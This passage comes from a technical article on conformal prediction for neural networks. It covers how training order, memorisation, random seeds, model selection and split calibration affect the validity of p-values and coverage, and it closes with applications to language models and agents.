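| Before step 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% | about 0.018 |
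| After step 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | about 0.018 |

Early documents had a large effect because the learning rate was still high, but thousands of later steps overwrote most of it. Late documents had a small effect that mostly survived. These two trends nearly cancel in the finished model, so the model appears to have forgotten nothing. Banaei and colleagues warn that this cancellation depends on the learning-rate schedule, which here lowered the rate linearly to zero. With a different schedule, a document's position in the training order could matter much more.

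In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found traces of the training order in several other language models. They measured the correlation between the likelihood a model assigns to a piece of its training text and when the model was trained on it. The correlation was small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but with up to a million text samples per model it was far too consistent to be chance. Reshuffling the data for later epochs did not erase it. In small models trained on children's stories for up to ten epochs, the final likelihoods still correlated with the order of many earlier epochs.

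The best-fitted example isn't always the most recent one, even over short periods. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tracked a language model's loss on single batches during training. The loss on a batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model had seen it, then rose back to the level of a model that had never seen it. A theoretical analysis in *Memorization Sinks* (2025) relates forgetting to the number of later steps and to how similar the network's activations are across examples. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found that larger batches reduced forgetting in a small network fitting a sine curve.

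Order also affects fine-tuning, in which a trained model trains further on a smaller data set. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on solutions to coding problems, once in a fixed order and once shuffled. Both versions fitted the current batch about equally well, but with the fixed order the loss on earlier batches stopped falling and slowly rose. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) fine-tuned models on several data sets in different orders and then tried to make them forget one of the sets. The models forgot that set most slowly when they had trained on it last, even with learning rates that decayed towards the end.

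### From losses to p-values

None of these experiments computed the p-values of full conformal prediction with the new example at a fixed place in the training order, and nobody seems to have published such a measurement for neural networks. We can still make rough estimates from the losses.

The correlations that Kuditipudi and colleagues found were usually no higher than 0.1. If the rank of the loss changes linearly with the place in training, a correlation of 0.1 would give the last training example an average p-value of 0.55 instead of 0.5, and the first an average of 0.45. A correlation of 0.001 would shift these averages by only 0.0005.

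The experiment by Banaei and colleagues can be used to estimate how p-values change when the network never trains on the new example, as when a program drops the last batch. A document that the model had seen once had a lower loss than a comparable unseen one in 51.9% of comparisons. An unseen example ranked among trained ones would therefore have an average p-value of about 0.48. If the losses were normally distributed, the error rate at the 5% level would be about 5.7%. One exposure hardly changes the ranking because documents differ so much in difficulty.

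These estimates apply to large models that see each text once. Because full conformal prediction requires so much retraining, people are more likely to use it with small data sets and many epochs. Repetition strengthens memorisation: in the same experiment, the gain grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, from 0.023 per token for scientific papers that the model saw once to 0.73 for those it saw 32 times. A new example that is included in every epoch benefits from this repetition as much as the old examples do. But if the program drops it each time, the gap between it and the old examples grows with every epoch, and the error rate could come much closer to the extreme values of the memorisation formula.

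The nearest direct experiments concern a different method. Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026), in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, study models that learn from a stream of examples, with no restriction on how the order affects training. Their method compares the new example with old example i using the model as it was just before it trained on example i. That model has seen neither of the two, so each single comparison is fair. The p-value counts the comparisons in which the old example is at least as strange:

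$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : s_i(z_i) \ge s_i(z_{n+1})\}}{n+1} ,$$

where sᵢ is the score from the model trained on the first i − 1 examples.

This p-value may not be valid, because the comparisons use different models and so do not produce a single ranking. But Cheng and colleagues prove that for exchangeable data the error rate is at most 2ε, however the model changes during training. They also construct scores for which the error rate comes arbitrarily close to 2ε, so the factor of two can't be improved without further assumptions. If the scores stabilize as training continues, the error rate approaches ε. In their simulations of linear regression with 40,000 examples, coverage was extremely close to its target, and they report that the method also works for networks trained in one pass on handwritten digits. In single-fit scoring, the model has already trained on the old examples when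 it scores them, so the bound does not apply and the error rate can reach 100%.

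## Random initialisation, shuffling and seeds

Random starting weights and shuffling make the scores depend on chance as well as on the data. Such training doesn't produce the same network for every stored order of the examples, so its scores are not symmetric in the sense used so far. But it may still treat the examples alike on average. For example, the one-weight network that started at 0 ended at 5 or 4, depending on the order of its two examples. If the program tosses a coin to choose the order, the weight will end at 4 or 5 with equal probability, whatever the order in the file.

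Training is symmetric in distribution if reordering the stored examples does not change the probability of any possible result. Several papers state that this condition is sufficient for conformal prediction. Barber and colleagues do so in a footnote, and Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, give the example of training on batches drawn uniformly at random. Sornwanee argues that the condition is insufficient and lists both papers among four that he considers mistaken. Whether he is right depends on how many models are used to compute the scores.

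### One model for all the scores

Symmetry in distribution is enough for single-fit scoring. Angelopoulos and colleagues define it to mean that, for any fixed list of examples to be scored, the joint distribution of the scores does not depend on the order of the training examples.

Write ξ for the random numbers used in training and S(z, ξ) for the list of n + 1 scores. For any fixed data z and any reordering π,

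$$\pi S(z, \xi) \overset{d}{=} S(\pi z, \xi) .$$

Both sides list the scores of the same examples in the same order, but the model on the left was trained on z and the one on the right on πz. By assumption, this difference doesn't affect the joint distribution of the scores. This equality in distribution replaces the exact equality in the proof for symmetric scores. The rest of that proof stays the same as long as ξ is independent of the data, so the scores are exchangeable and the p-values are valid.

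Random shuffling gives any training algorithm this symmetry, a result that Angelopoulos and colleagues set as an exercise. The shuffle must include the new example and happen before the program forms batches. Dropping the last incomplete batch then does no harm on average, because every example is equally likely to be dropped. A program that shuffles only the old examples and appends the new one is not symmetric.

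Coverage depends only on the run with the true label, so a user can reuse one random seed for all ten candidate digits. This may be preferable, because chance then contributes less to the differences between the p-values.

### Sornwanee's counterexample

Leave-one-out scoring uses n + 1 models, and symmetry in distribution does not constrain how their results vary together. Sornwanee's counterexample has two training examples and one new example, with labels drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. It uses Brownian motion, a continuous random path that starts at 0 and has a normally distributed height at time t, with mean 0 and variance t.

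The program draws two independent paths, B and B′. The score of a left-out example is

$$\alpha = B(y) + B'(1-y) ,$$

where y is the label of the last example in the training data. The variance of this sum is y + (1 − y) = 1, so each score on its own has a standard normal distribution, whatever the training data and their order. The training is therefore symmetric in distribution. But all three models use the same two paths:

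| Example left out | Labels in the training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First old example | y₂, y₃ | B(y₃) + B′(1 − y₃) |
| Second old example | y₁, y₃ | B(y₃) + B′(1 − y₃) |
| New example | y₁, y₂ | B(y₂) + B′(1 − y₂) |

The two old examples always have the same score. The new example's score is equally likely to be higher or lower than theirs, so the p-value is 1/3 with probability 1/2 and 1 otherwise. A valid p-value would equal 1/3 no more than a third of the time.

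Sornwanee defines the p-value in the opposite direction, as the share of examples whose scores are no higher than the new example's. His p-value equals 1/3 when the new score is the lowest, while the one used here equals 1/3 when the new score is the highest. Both events have probability 1/2, so converting between the two definitions does not change the result.

The model is similar to the one that predicts the last label, but randomised. More data don't help it, because however many old examples there are, they all share one score and the new example has another. In a footnote, Sornwanee gives an even simpler failure, in which the program draws a single random number as the score for all the old examples and a separate one for the new example. With 99 old examples, the new one is the strangest half the time and gets a p-value of 0.01, so a user testing at the 1% level would reject the true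 label 50% of the time.

This simpler version treats the new example differently from the start, whereas in the Brownian version every model uses the same procedure. The Brownian version gives valid p-values if we either draw fresh paths for each model or use single-fit scoring. Fresh paths make the three scores independent standard normal numbers, so every rank is equally likely. Single-fit scoring gives all three examples the same score, so the p-value is always 1, which is valid but useless.

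### How far the criticism reaches

Barber and colleagues define full conformal prediction with a single model trained on all n + 1 examples. Their footnote is correct under that definition, provided that the fitted model as a whole has the same distribution whatever the order of the examples. Sornwanee describes their claim as one about leave-one-out scoring, but Bian and Barber also use the single-model definition.

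However, Bian and Barber also apply their remark to the jackknife+. For each old example, this method trains a model on the other old examples and uses it to compare the left-out example with the new one. Its error rate is at most 2ε if the training is symmetric. The proof requires the whole table of comparisons to be exchangeable, and when the models share random numbers, this can fail even if each model separately is symmetric in distribution. The error bound still holds in Sornwanee's own example, because his score doesn't depend on the example being scored and so every comparison is a tie. But the example shows that the proof needs a stronger condition than the remark states.

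Shared randomness can easily upset the symmetry between old and new examples. One case is the method in *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (Kim, Xu and Barber, 2020), which trains many models on random resamples of the old data. To save computation, it builds each leave-one-out prediction from the models whose resamples lack the left-out example. With 100 resamples, each made by drawing 40 times with replacement from 40 old examples, about 36 on average lack a given old example, but all 100 lack the new one.

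Kim and colleagues restore the symmetry by drawing the number of models from a binomial distribution. The result is the same as if the program had resampled from all n + 1 examples and thrown away every resample containing the new one. They prove that the error rate is at most 2ε, on average over any randomness in training. They don't expect the random number of models to matter much in practice when there are many. Coverage was close to the 90% target in their tests on three data sets with linear models, random forests and neural networks.

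*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (2024) uses a stricter definition of symmetry in its proof for leave-one-out methods. The definition requires that, for every reordering of the data, a matching change to the random numbers gives exactly the same model. This excludes the Brownian example, but it is still not enough for conformal p-values if the models share a seed, as a less artificial example shows.

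### Reusing a seed for every model

Suppose the seed fixes separate random numbers for each place in the training order, as it might for random distortions of training images. Let gⱼ(z) be the effect of training on example z in place j, and suppose the score of a left-out example is the sum of these effects over all n places. For simplicity, let the effects be independent draws from one normal distribution, across both examples and places. The sum then has the same distribution whatever the training order.

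With the new example stored last, the model without example i and the model without example i + 1 train on almost the same sequence. They differ only in place i, which example i + 1 fills in one case and example i in the other. The scores therefore differ by

$$\alpha_{i+1} - \alpha_i = g_i(z_i) - g_i(z_{i+1}) .$$

These differences are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so the scores form a random walk through the file, and the new example is its last point. A random walk is more likely to be at its highest point at an end than in the middle. The probability that the new example is the strangest is

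$$\binom{2n}{n} \frac{1}{4^n} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi n}} .$$

With two old examples, this probability is 3/8 instead of the permitted 1/3. With 99 old examples, it is about 5.7% instead of the permitted 1%. Shuffling doesn't help if every model uses the same seed to shuffle the file positions in the same way, because neighbouring models still differ in only one place.

In this example, the scores consist entirely of seed-dependent noise. A real network's scores also depend on how difficult each data point is, which should weaken the effect. Sornwanee reports no experiments with networks, so the size of the violation in practice is unknown. The remedy is to use a new seed for each model.

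### A sufficient condition

Sornwanee proves that leave-one-out scoring gives valid p-values if there is some random quantity C, possibly shared by all the models, such that two things hold once C is known:

- the n + 1 scores are independent of one another for any fixed data;
- the distribution of each score depends only on the left-out example and the bag of the others, and not on their order or on which of the n + 1 models computes it.

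The proof fixes the data and C. Because the scores are independent, their joint distribution is a product with one factor per example:

$$P(\alpha_1 \in A_1, \dots, \alpha_{n+1} \in A_{n+1} \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{n+1} Q_C(A_i;\, z_i,\, \text{bag of the others}) ,$$

where Q_C is the distribution of a single score. Reordering the data only reorders the factors, so each example takes its score distribution along with it. Averaging over C preserves this property, and the scores are then exchangeable whenever the data are.

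If C is empty, the condition covers models with independent seeds. If C contains all the random numbers, each model must be exactly symmetric once the seed is known. This holds, for example, when all the models start from the same random weights and every step uses the entire data set. C can also contain only the starting weights, so that the models share them but each shuffles its data afresh. No choice of C works in the Brownian example, because the scores are dependent unless we condition on the paths, and then they depend on the order of the data.

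Early in his paper, Sornwanee gives training with fixed starting weights and stochastic descent as an example of deterministic, symmetric training. His later discussion contradicts this and is right, because stochastic descent with a fixed seed selects examples by their position in the file.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Another approach, which Sornwanee credits to Vovk and colleagues, attaches a random number to each example and treats the number as part of the data. The extended examples are still exchangeable, and a program that trains on them in the order of their numbers treats them symmetrically. The leave-one-out models all share one random order, so their scores can be dependent, but the p-values are still valid.

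### What each set-up guarantees

The table below applies when the data are exchangeable and training involves no random choices other than those listed. "Batches" means that each step uses only part of the data.

| Training set-up | Single-fit scoring | Leave-one-out scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Entire data set in every step, same starting weights for all models | Valid for any starting weights | Valid for any starting weights |
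| Batches, fresh random seed for every model | Valid on average over seeds | Valid on average over seeds |
| Batches, one random seed reused for every model | Valid on average over seeds | No guarantee |
| Batches, shared starting weights, fresh shuffle for every model | Valid on average over shuffles | Valid on average over shuffles |
| Batches, one particular seed, such as 42 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
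| Batches, one particular seed, examples sorted by content first | Valid for that seed | Valid for that seed |
| Seed chosen after seeing the prediction sets | No guarantee at level ε | No guarantee at level ε |

The third row is the one on which Sornwanee and the papers he criticises appear to disagree. They are describing different columns.

### One seed or the average over seeds

An average over seeds can hide large differences between them. Suppose a network memorises 50 of 100 examples, and the seed determines which positions in the file it memorises. For half of all seeds, the network memorises the new example, which then has a score of zero and a p-value of 1, so the user never rejects the true label. For the other half, the error rate at the 5% level is 10%, as in the earlier calculation, so the average over all seeds is exactly 5%.

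A user who sets the seed to 42 in every run, so that others can reproduce the results, may have a good seed or a bad one. Drawing one seed at random and keeping it for a thousand predictions doesn't solve this. Averaged over the possible seeds, each prediction has an error rate of at most 5%, but an unlucky draw affects all thousand. With a fresh seed for each prediction, good and bad seeds can balance out, and the user can record the seeds to keep the results reproducible.

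Sorting the examples offers a guarantee for each individual seed. Sornwanee notes in passing that a program could sort the examples before it uses any random numbers. If the sorting depends only on the contents of the examples, including the candidate label, the file's original order no longer matters. The trained network is then a function of the bag and the seed, as in Shafer and Vovk's definition of the score. Sorting can't distinguish identical examples, but swapping them doesn't change the training.

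None of these guarantees holds if the user can choose freely among seeds. Suppose a user trains with ten independent seeds and keeps the smallest prediction set. If each seed alone has an error rate of exactly 5%, the probability that at least one of the ten sets misses the true label ranges from 5% if the seeds always agree to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if their errors are independent. The smallest set is often the one that misses, because it contains the fewest labels. Choosing a seed by its results on calibration data causes a similar problem.

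Some ways of selecting among trained networks leave the p-values valid. With single-fit scoring, for example, a program can train ten networks for each candidate label and keep the one with the lowest average loss on all n + 1 examples. The average counts the new example in the same way as every other, so training and selection together are still symmetric in distribution.

### Combining the results of several seeds

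Instead of choosing a seed, a user can combine the p-values that several seeds give for the same label. Their plain average is not a valid p-value, as *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) points out. Suppose that different seeds give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 for an unlucky 10% of data sets, and between 0.1 and 1 for the rest. The p-value from a single random seed is then uniform between 0 and 1, and so valid. But the average over many seeds is close to 0.05 for every unlucky data set, so values of about 0.05 occur 10% of the time.

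Twice the average is valid, however the p-values depend on one another. The proof uses an inequality from *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024). For a valid p-value P and any v between 0 and 1, the average amount by which P falls short of v is

$$E\left[(v-P)_+\right] = \int_0^v P(P \le u)\, du \;\le\; \int_0^v u \, du = \frac{v^2}{2} ,$$

where the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. The shortfall of an average is at most the average of the shortfalls, so the same bound holds for the mean P̄ of several p-values. Now set v = ε. Whenever P̄ is at most ε/2, it falls short of ε by at least ε/2. This can happen with probability at most (ε²/2)/(ε/2) = ε, so 2P̄ is a valid p-value. The example with the unlucky data sets shows that no factor smaller than 2 would work for every number of seeds.

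Doubling the average p-value makes labels harder to reject. If a label has a p-value of 0.03 under every seed, it would be rejected at the 5% level using any one seed, but twice the average is 0.06, so the label stays in the prediction set. The smallest possible p-value also doubles, to 2/(n + 1), where n is the number of old examples, so rejecting any label at the 5% level takes at least 39 old examples instead of 19.

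*Combining p-values via averaging* also covers other rules that hold under any dependence. Suppose five seeds give p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.12:

| Rule for five p-values | Combined p-value |
|---|---|
| Twice the average | 0.080 |
| Five times the smallest (Bonferroni) | 0.050 |
| 5/3 times the third smallest, the median | 0.033 |
| e ≈ 2.72 times the geometric mean | 0.073 |
| e ln 5 ≈ 4.37 times the harmonic mean | 0.091 |

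The user has to choose a rule before seeing the p-values, because picking the rule with the lowest result in the table would repeat the mistake of picking the best seed. The Bonferroni rule is particularly conservative when the seeds agree, turning five p-values of 0.03 into 0.15.

Such rules have to allow for the worst kind of dependence, and *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) calls them conservative. It instead repeats the analysis on subsamples of the data, which for a network would mean many more training runs. *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) gives an improvement that takes less computation, which is to compare the average with a random threshold, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2ε, instead of with ε/2. The inequality above, with v = 2ε, shows that the error rate is still at most ε. With probability 3/4 the random threshold is above ε/2 and so makes rejection easier, but it also makes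 the prediction set depend on one more random draw. Averaging e-values requires no correction, because their plain average is always an e-value, as *MATCH* (2026) notes.

With single-fit scoring, the user can avoid the factor of 2 by averaging scores instead of p-values. The program trains five networks on the same n + 1 examples, gives each example its average score over the five, and ranks the averages once. The five seeds can be treated as one longer seed, so the proof for a single model still applies. For ten candidate digits, this takes 50 training runs per image, the same as computing five p-values for each digit.

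### Randomness at prediction time

Some models give random outputs even after training. A language model may sample its answers, and a network with Monte Carlo dropout removes random units at each prediction. If each example gets its own independent random numbers, drawn from the same distribution and used in the same way, the p-values are still valid on average over those numbers. In single-fit scoring, all examples share one trained model, and the extra noise doesn't favour any of them. In leave-one-out scoring, independent noise is also compatible with Sornwanee's condition if the models themselves satisfy it.

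Unequal treatment can cause large errors here too, so the new example needs as many dropout passes as the old ones. To save time, a user might average each old example's score over many passes, store the result, and score the new example with a single pass. If the scores were only noise around zero, the old averages would all be close to zero, and the new score would be well above them about half the time. In those cases the p-value would be 1/(n + 1), almost as in Sornwanee's simplest example.

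Fixing the seed at prediction time makes scores depend on position again. If the program scores the examples in file order, the new example always comes last and always gets the same random numbers. Sorting the examples before scoring solves this for a local program, but not for a language model hosted by a company, where the user may be unable to control the random numbers. The guarantee then holds only on average over the model's random outputs, and only if those outputs are independent across requests.

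## Split conformal prediction: separate data for training and calibration

In split conformal prediction, the user sets aside some labelled examples as a calibration set before training the network on the rest. The method later ranks the new example only among the calibration examples. The network never trains on the new example, so that example has no place in the training order. Papadopoulos and three colleagues proposed this method in 2002, as inductive conformal prediction, because the original method needed too much computation.

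With n labelled examples, q of them for calibration, the method works as follows:

1. Train the network on the other n − q examples.
2. Compute the strangeness score α_i of each calibration example with the trained network.
3. For a new input x and each candidate label y, compute the score α(x, y) with the same network.
4. Compute the p-value of each label from its rank among the calibration scores:

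$$p(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{i \text{ in the calibration set} : \alpha_i \ge \alpha(x,y)\}}{q+1} .$$

The first two steps happen only once. Each new input then requires one pass through the network, which gives the scores for all candidate labels.

The method also works for numerical labels, because a candidate number changes only the new example's score, not the network's weights. Papadopoulos and Haralambous use the absolute residual as the score and obtain the prediction interval directly, by extending the network's prediction on both sides by the s-th largest calibration residual, where s is ε(q + 1) rounded down. With q = 99 calibration examples and ε = 0.05, s is 5. If the fifth-largest residual is 3.2 degrees, every temperature forecast has a margin of 3.2 degrees on each side.

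### Why training order and seeds no longer matter

The trained weights w depend on the training examples, their order and the seed, but not on the calibration examples or the new one. Each score is a fixed function A(w, z) of a single example z. Swapping the new example with a calibration example leaves w unchanged and only swaps their scores. If the q calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, their scores are too, so the p-values are valid.

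Angelopoulos and colleagues treat split conformal prediction as a special case of full conformal prediction. The calibration set takes the place of the training data, and the "training program" returns the same finished network whatever data it receives. The program is therefore symmetric, no matter how the network was trained.

Split conformal prediction gives valid p-values for the model that predicts the last label it trained on. With the labels 1, 2 and 6 in random order, the model is trained on the first, calibrated on the second and tested on the third. Whichever label the model predicts, the other two are equally likely to be the new one, so the p-value is 1/2 with probability 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The same model gave invalid p-values with single-fit scoring and the new label first in the training order.

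Memorisation does not break the guarantee either, because the network scores only examples it was not trained on. The guarantee holds for each seed separately, including 42, as long as the user chooses the seed without looking at the calibration results.

In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) states the coverage guarantee assuming only that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable. The training data can come from another hospital or a simulator, which may make the network less accurate but doesn't affect coverage. Drift in the data between calibration and use still affects coverage.

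### The first experiments with networks

Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman (2007) first applied split conformal prediction to neural networks in *Conformal Prediction with Neural Networks*. Papadopoulos described experiments on three public data sets in his 2008 chapter. Satellite contains soil images, Shuttle contains space shuttle records, and Segment contains outdoor images in seven classes, such as brick and sky. Each network had one hidden layer with 11 to 23 units.

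| | Satellite | Shuttle | Segment (ten runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | 4,435 | 43,500 | 2,079 per run |
| Of these, for calibration | 199 | 999 | 199 per run |
| New examples | 2,000 | 14,500 | 231 per run |
| Wrong labels, ordinary network | 10.24% | 0.0414% | 3.20% |
| Wrong labels, split conformal | 10.40% | 0.0414% | 3.46% |
| Time, ordinary network | 1,321 s | 16,569 s | 4,982 s |
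| Time, split conformal | 1,077 s | 11,418 s | 5,322 s |
| Estimated time, full conformal | 183 days | 53 years | 93 days |

Holding out a calibration set lowered accuracy by at most 0.26 percentage points. On the Shuttle dataset, both networks mislabelled six of the 14,500 records. Split conformal prediction was usually faster than ordinary training because it trained on fewer examples, but on the Segment dataset it was slower because it needed more epochs.

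Papadopoulos did not run full conformal prediction but estimated how long it would take. His estimates match the number of training runs multiplied by the time of one run. For Satellite, 2,000 inputs with six candidate labels each require 12,000 runs of 1,321 seconds, or 183 days with single-fit scoring. Leave-one-out scoring would take 4,436 times as long, more than 2,000 years. Computers are much faster now, but the number of runs is the same.

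With the difference between outputs as the strangeness score, the prediction sets missed the true label this often:

| Significance level | Satellite | Shuttle | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.11% | 0.77% | 0.95% |
| 5% | 4.67% | 6.48% | 3.68% |
| 10% | 9.59% | 10.92% | 6.71% |

At the 5% level, 84% of the Satellite sets and 98% of the Segment sets contained a single label.

### How the error rate varies with the calibration set

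The 6.48% error rate on Shuttle does not by itself show a violation, because all 14,500 predictions used the same 999 calibration examples, and a single calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance. If the errors had been independent, each with a 5% chance, the observed rate would have had a standard deviation of only 0.18 points, and an excess of 1.48 points would have been almost impossible.

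Suppose the examples are independent and no scores tie. At ε = 0.05, the prediction set misses the true label when the new score is higher than the 50th-largest of the 999 calibration scores. For a given calibration set, the error rate is therefore the share of all possible examples that score higher than this cutoff. For each calibration score, the share of possible examples that score higher is a random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The error rate is the 50th-smallest of 999 such numbers. It has a Beta(50, 950) distribution, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of

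$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1001}} \approx 0.0069 .$$

The excess on Shuttle is then about two standard deviations. If we also account for chance variation among the test records, the probability of an error rate of 6.48% or more is roughly 1 in 40. The table has nine error rates, so one deviation of this size is no evidence against the theorem.

In general, the distribution is Beta(k, q + 1 − k), where k is ε(q + 1) rounded down. Vovk gives an equivalent formula in terms of the binomial distribution and shows that it holds for any training set. Ties can only make high error rates less likely. At ε = 0.05, the spread is:

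| Calibration examples | Standard deviation of the error rate | Error rate that one calibration set in ten exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.8 points | 11.4% |
| 99 | 2.2 points | 7.9% |
| 199 | 1.5 points | 7.0% |
| 999 | 0.7 points | 5.9% |
| 9,999 | 0.2 points | 5.3% |

A user who wants more certainty about the error rate for a particular calibration set can lower the significance level. With 999 calibration examples, a level of 4.1% keeps the error rate at or below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets. Unlike coverage itself, this result requires independent draws, not just exchangeability.

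### Using the calibration data twice

The training examples may influence the network in any way, but the calibration examples must not influence it. Early stopping often breaks this rule. During training, the program regularly measures the loss on held-out examples and keeps the version of the network with the lowest loss. If the same examples are also used for calibration, the program has chosen the network partly because it happened to do well on them. Their scores therefore tend to be lower than those of new examples, so the true label of a new input gets low p-values too often. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) mentions such double use in a footnote.

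An extreme case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose ten networks are equally accurate, their residuals are independent of one another, and the user keeps the one with the narrowest intervals at ε = 0.05. With 19 calibration examples, each interval extends as far as the network's largest calibration residual, and the coverage of the chosen network is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{10} \frac{19j}{19j+1} \approx 0.859 .$$

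The error rate is 14.1% instead of 5%. With 999 calibration examples it is only about 6.1%, because the ten networks' error rates then differ much less. Choosing among ten seeds by their calibration results has the same effect. Early stopping should raise the error rate less, because versions of one network from successive epochs are similar.

Experiments support this. In *Conformal inference is (almost) free for neural networks trained with early stopping*, Liang, Zhou and Sesia (2023) found that double use without correction often performed about as well as their own valid method, especially with large data sets. They still recommend the valid method where possible, because double use can fail.

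The loss of coverage grows with the number of parameters the user tunes. In *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tuned and calibrated an image classifier on the same 1,000 images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Most methods lost hardly any coverage, but the loss was large for vector scaling, which adjusts the outputs for each class separately, and for fine-tuning part of the network. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, increasing the calibration set from 6,000 to 10,000 images cut the loss from vector scaling by about half.

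Reusing calibration data can also weaken the guarantee in programs with several stages. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) calculates the effect exactly for random numbers between 0 and 1. A first test should pass at least half of the numbers and a second at least half of the survivors, so a new number should pass both with probability at least 25%. The first test passes low numbers and the second passes high ones. With 40 calibration numbers, the first cutoff is the 21st-smallest. Calibrating the second test on the 21 survivors puts its cutoff at the 11th-smallest. A new number is equally likely to fall into any of the 41 gaps around the calibration numbers, and 10 of these lie between the cutoffs. The probability of passing both tests is therefore 10/41, or 24.4%, slightly below the promised 25%.

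### Correcting for the selection

The simplest correction is to split the data three ways, with separate examples for training, early stopping and calibration. This leaves less data for each purpose.

Liang, Zhou and Sesia instead use the new example when choosing the network. Their program saves about 100 versions of the network during a single training run. For each candidate label, it adds the new example to the held-out data, chooses the version with the lowest total loss on the combined data, and computes the scores with it. The p-values are valid because the selection treats the new example the same way as the held-out examples. This applies full conformal prediction to the selection instead of the training, so ten candidate labels need ten selections but only one training run. Saving 100 versions of ResNet50, a common image network, takes about 10 GB.

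For numerical labels, the program can't try every candidate, but the squared-error loss makes this unnecessary. Each version's total loss is a parabola as a function of the candidate label. The program therefore only has to handle a limited number of intervals, within each of which a single version has the lowest total loss.

The researchers tested this method with 500 to 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The new method used 75% of the images for training, compared with 50% for the three-way split. Both reached the 90% target, but the new method gave smaller prediction sets.

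In *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024) extended the idea to any finite collection of trained models. In one experiment, they chose among 400 models of protein structure with 500 calibration examples and a coverage target of 90%. The models were random forests rather than neural networks, but the selection problem is the same.

| Method | Coverage | Average interval width |
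|---|---|---|
| Select and calibrate on the same data | 88.1% | 13.56 |
| Include the new example in the selection | 89.9% | 14.18 |
| Separate halves for selection and calibration | 90.2% | 14.44 |
| Same data, with a lower significance level | 99.2% | 19.76 |

The last method relies on a worst-case bound by Yang and Kuchibhotla. For 400 models and 500 examples, the bound allows a coverage loss of 9.5 points, so the user must set a significance level of about 0.5% to guarantee 90% coverage. The actual loss was 1.9 points. In simulations with 100 calibration examples and up to hundreds of models, the uncorrected method lost much more coverage.

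Other corrections suit other kinds of selection. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) lets the user choose a different predictor for each input and then recalibrates, but the choice must not depend on the calibration data. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) covers users who choose the significance level after seeing how large the sets are. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) deals with networks that can answer from an intermediate layer to save time. Even if each exit has an error rate of 5%, the overall rate can be higher when the program uses the data to choose an exit. With two exits, it could reach 10% if the program chose a wrong exit whenever there was one.

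### Scoring every example with the same function

The proof requires one fixed function that scores each example separately. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, can violate this. During training, it subtracts the batch average from each internal value and divides by the batch's standard deviation. If it still does this during scoring, an example's score depends on the other examples in its batch. For example, if the program scores the calibration examples in mixed batches of 128 and the new inputs in a batch that contains only 7s, the layer will subtract much of what makes the new inputs look like 7s.

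Programs normally avoid this by switching the network to evaluation mode, in which the layer uses averages stored during training. Forgetting to switch often produces no error message. Putting all the calibration examples and the new one into a single batch would also be valid, because they would all affect one another in the same way. However, the program would have to recompute every score for each new input.

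Updating the network after calibration causes a similar problem. Suppose a network's residuals are usually around 3 at calibration, and further training on poor data raises them to 5. New examples then look too unusual compared with the old scores, and coverage falls. If the update improves the network, the intervals are wider than necessary. Recomputing the calibration scores with the updated network restores the guarantee, provided the update did not use the calibration examples.

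### Language models and agents

Split conformal prediction suits large models because it needs only their outputs, so a user can calibrate someone else's model without access to its weights or training data. Cheng and colleagues give the example of scoring a language model's response by its average negative log-likelihood per token, which is high when the model assigns the response's tokens low probability. They also note that such systems keep changing, through fine-tuning, new versions or different prompts, while split conformal prediction assumes a single fixed model.

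If the calibration questions come from a public benchmark, the model may have memorised their answers during training. New questions are then harder for the model than the calibration questions, so their correct answers get low p-values too often. Using calibration questions that were not in the training data and are of the same kind as the new ones avoids this.

Many of these systems also vary the amount of computation for each input. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) samples several responses to each question and uses the rank of the correct answer among them as the score. The number of samples may depend on the question and the responses so far, but not on the correct answer. The same stopping rule must apply in calibration and in use. Calibrating with a fixed number of samples and then stopping early in use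 breaks exchangeability.

*Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis* (2026) describes a similar system for defects on semiconductor wafers. A program collects measurements one at a time until the classifier's confidence is high enough. Calibration uses the same stopping rule, so the scores are exchangeable even though different wafers need different numbers of measurements. The system then uses the calibrated thresholds to change the stopping rule, and the paper states that this voids the exact guarantee.

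*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) argues against using calibration to decide when a language model has reasoned long enough. A calibrated rule applies to one combination of model, data set and token budget, and the user has to tune it again whenever one of them changes. The paper's method accumulates evidence as the model reasons, much like the gambler's capital in the tests of exchangeability, and limits the probability of stopping too early. It does not guarantee coverage of the correct answer, but the paper suggests adding a conformal step for that.

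### The price of the split

Examples used for calibration can't also be used to train the network. On the Satellite dataset, Papadopoulos set aside 4.5% of the labelled data for calibration and lost little accuracy. With only 200 labelled examples, a calibration set of 99 would use about half of them.

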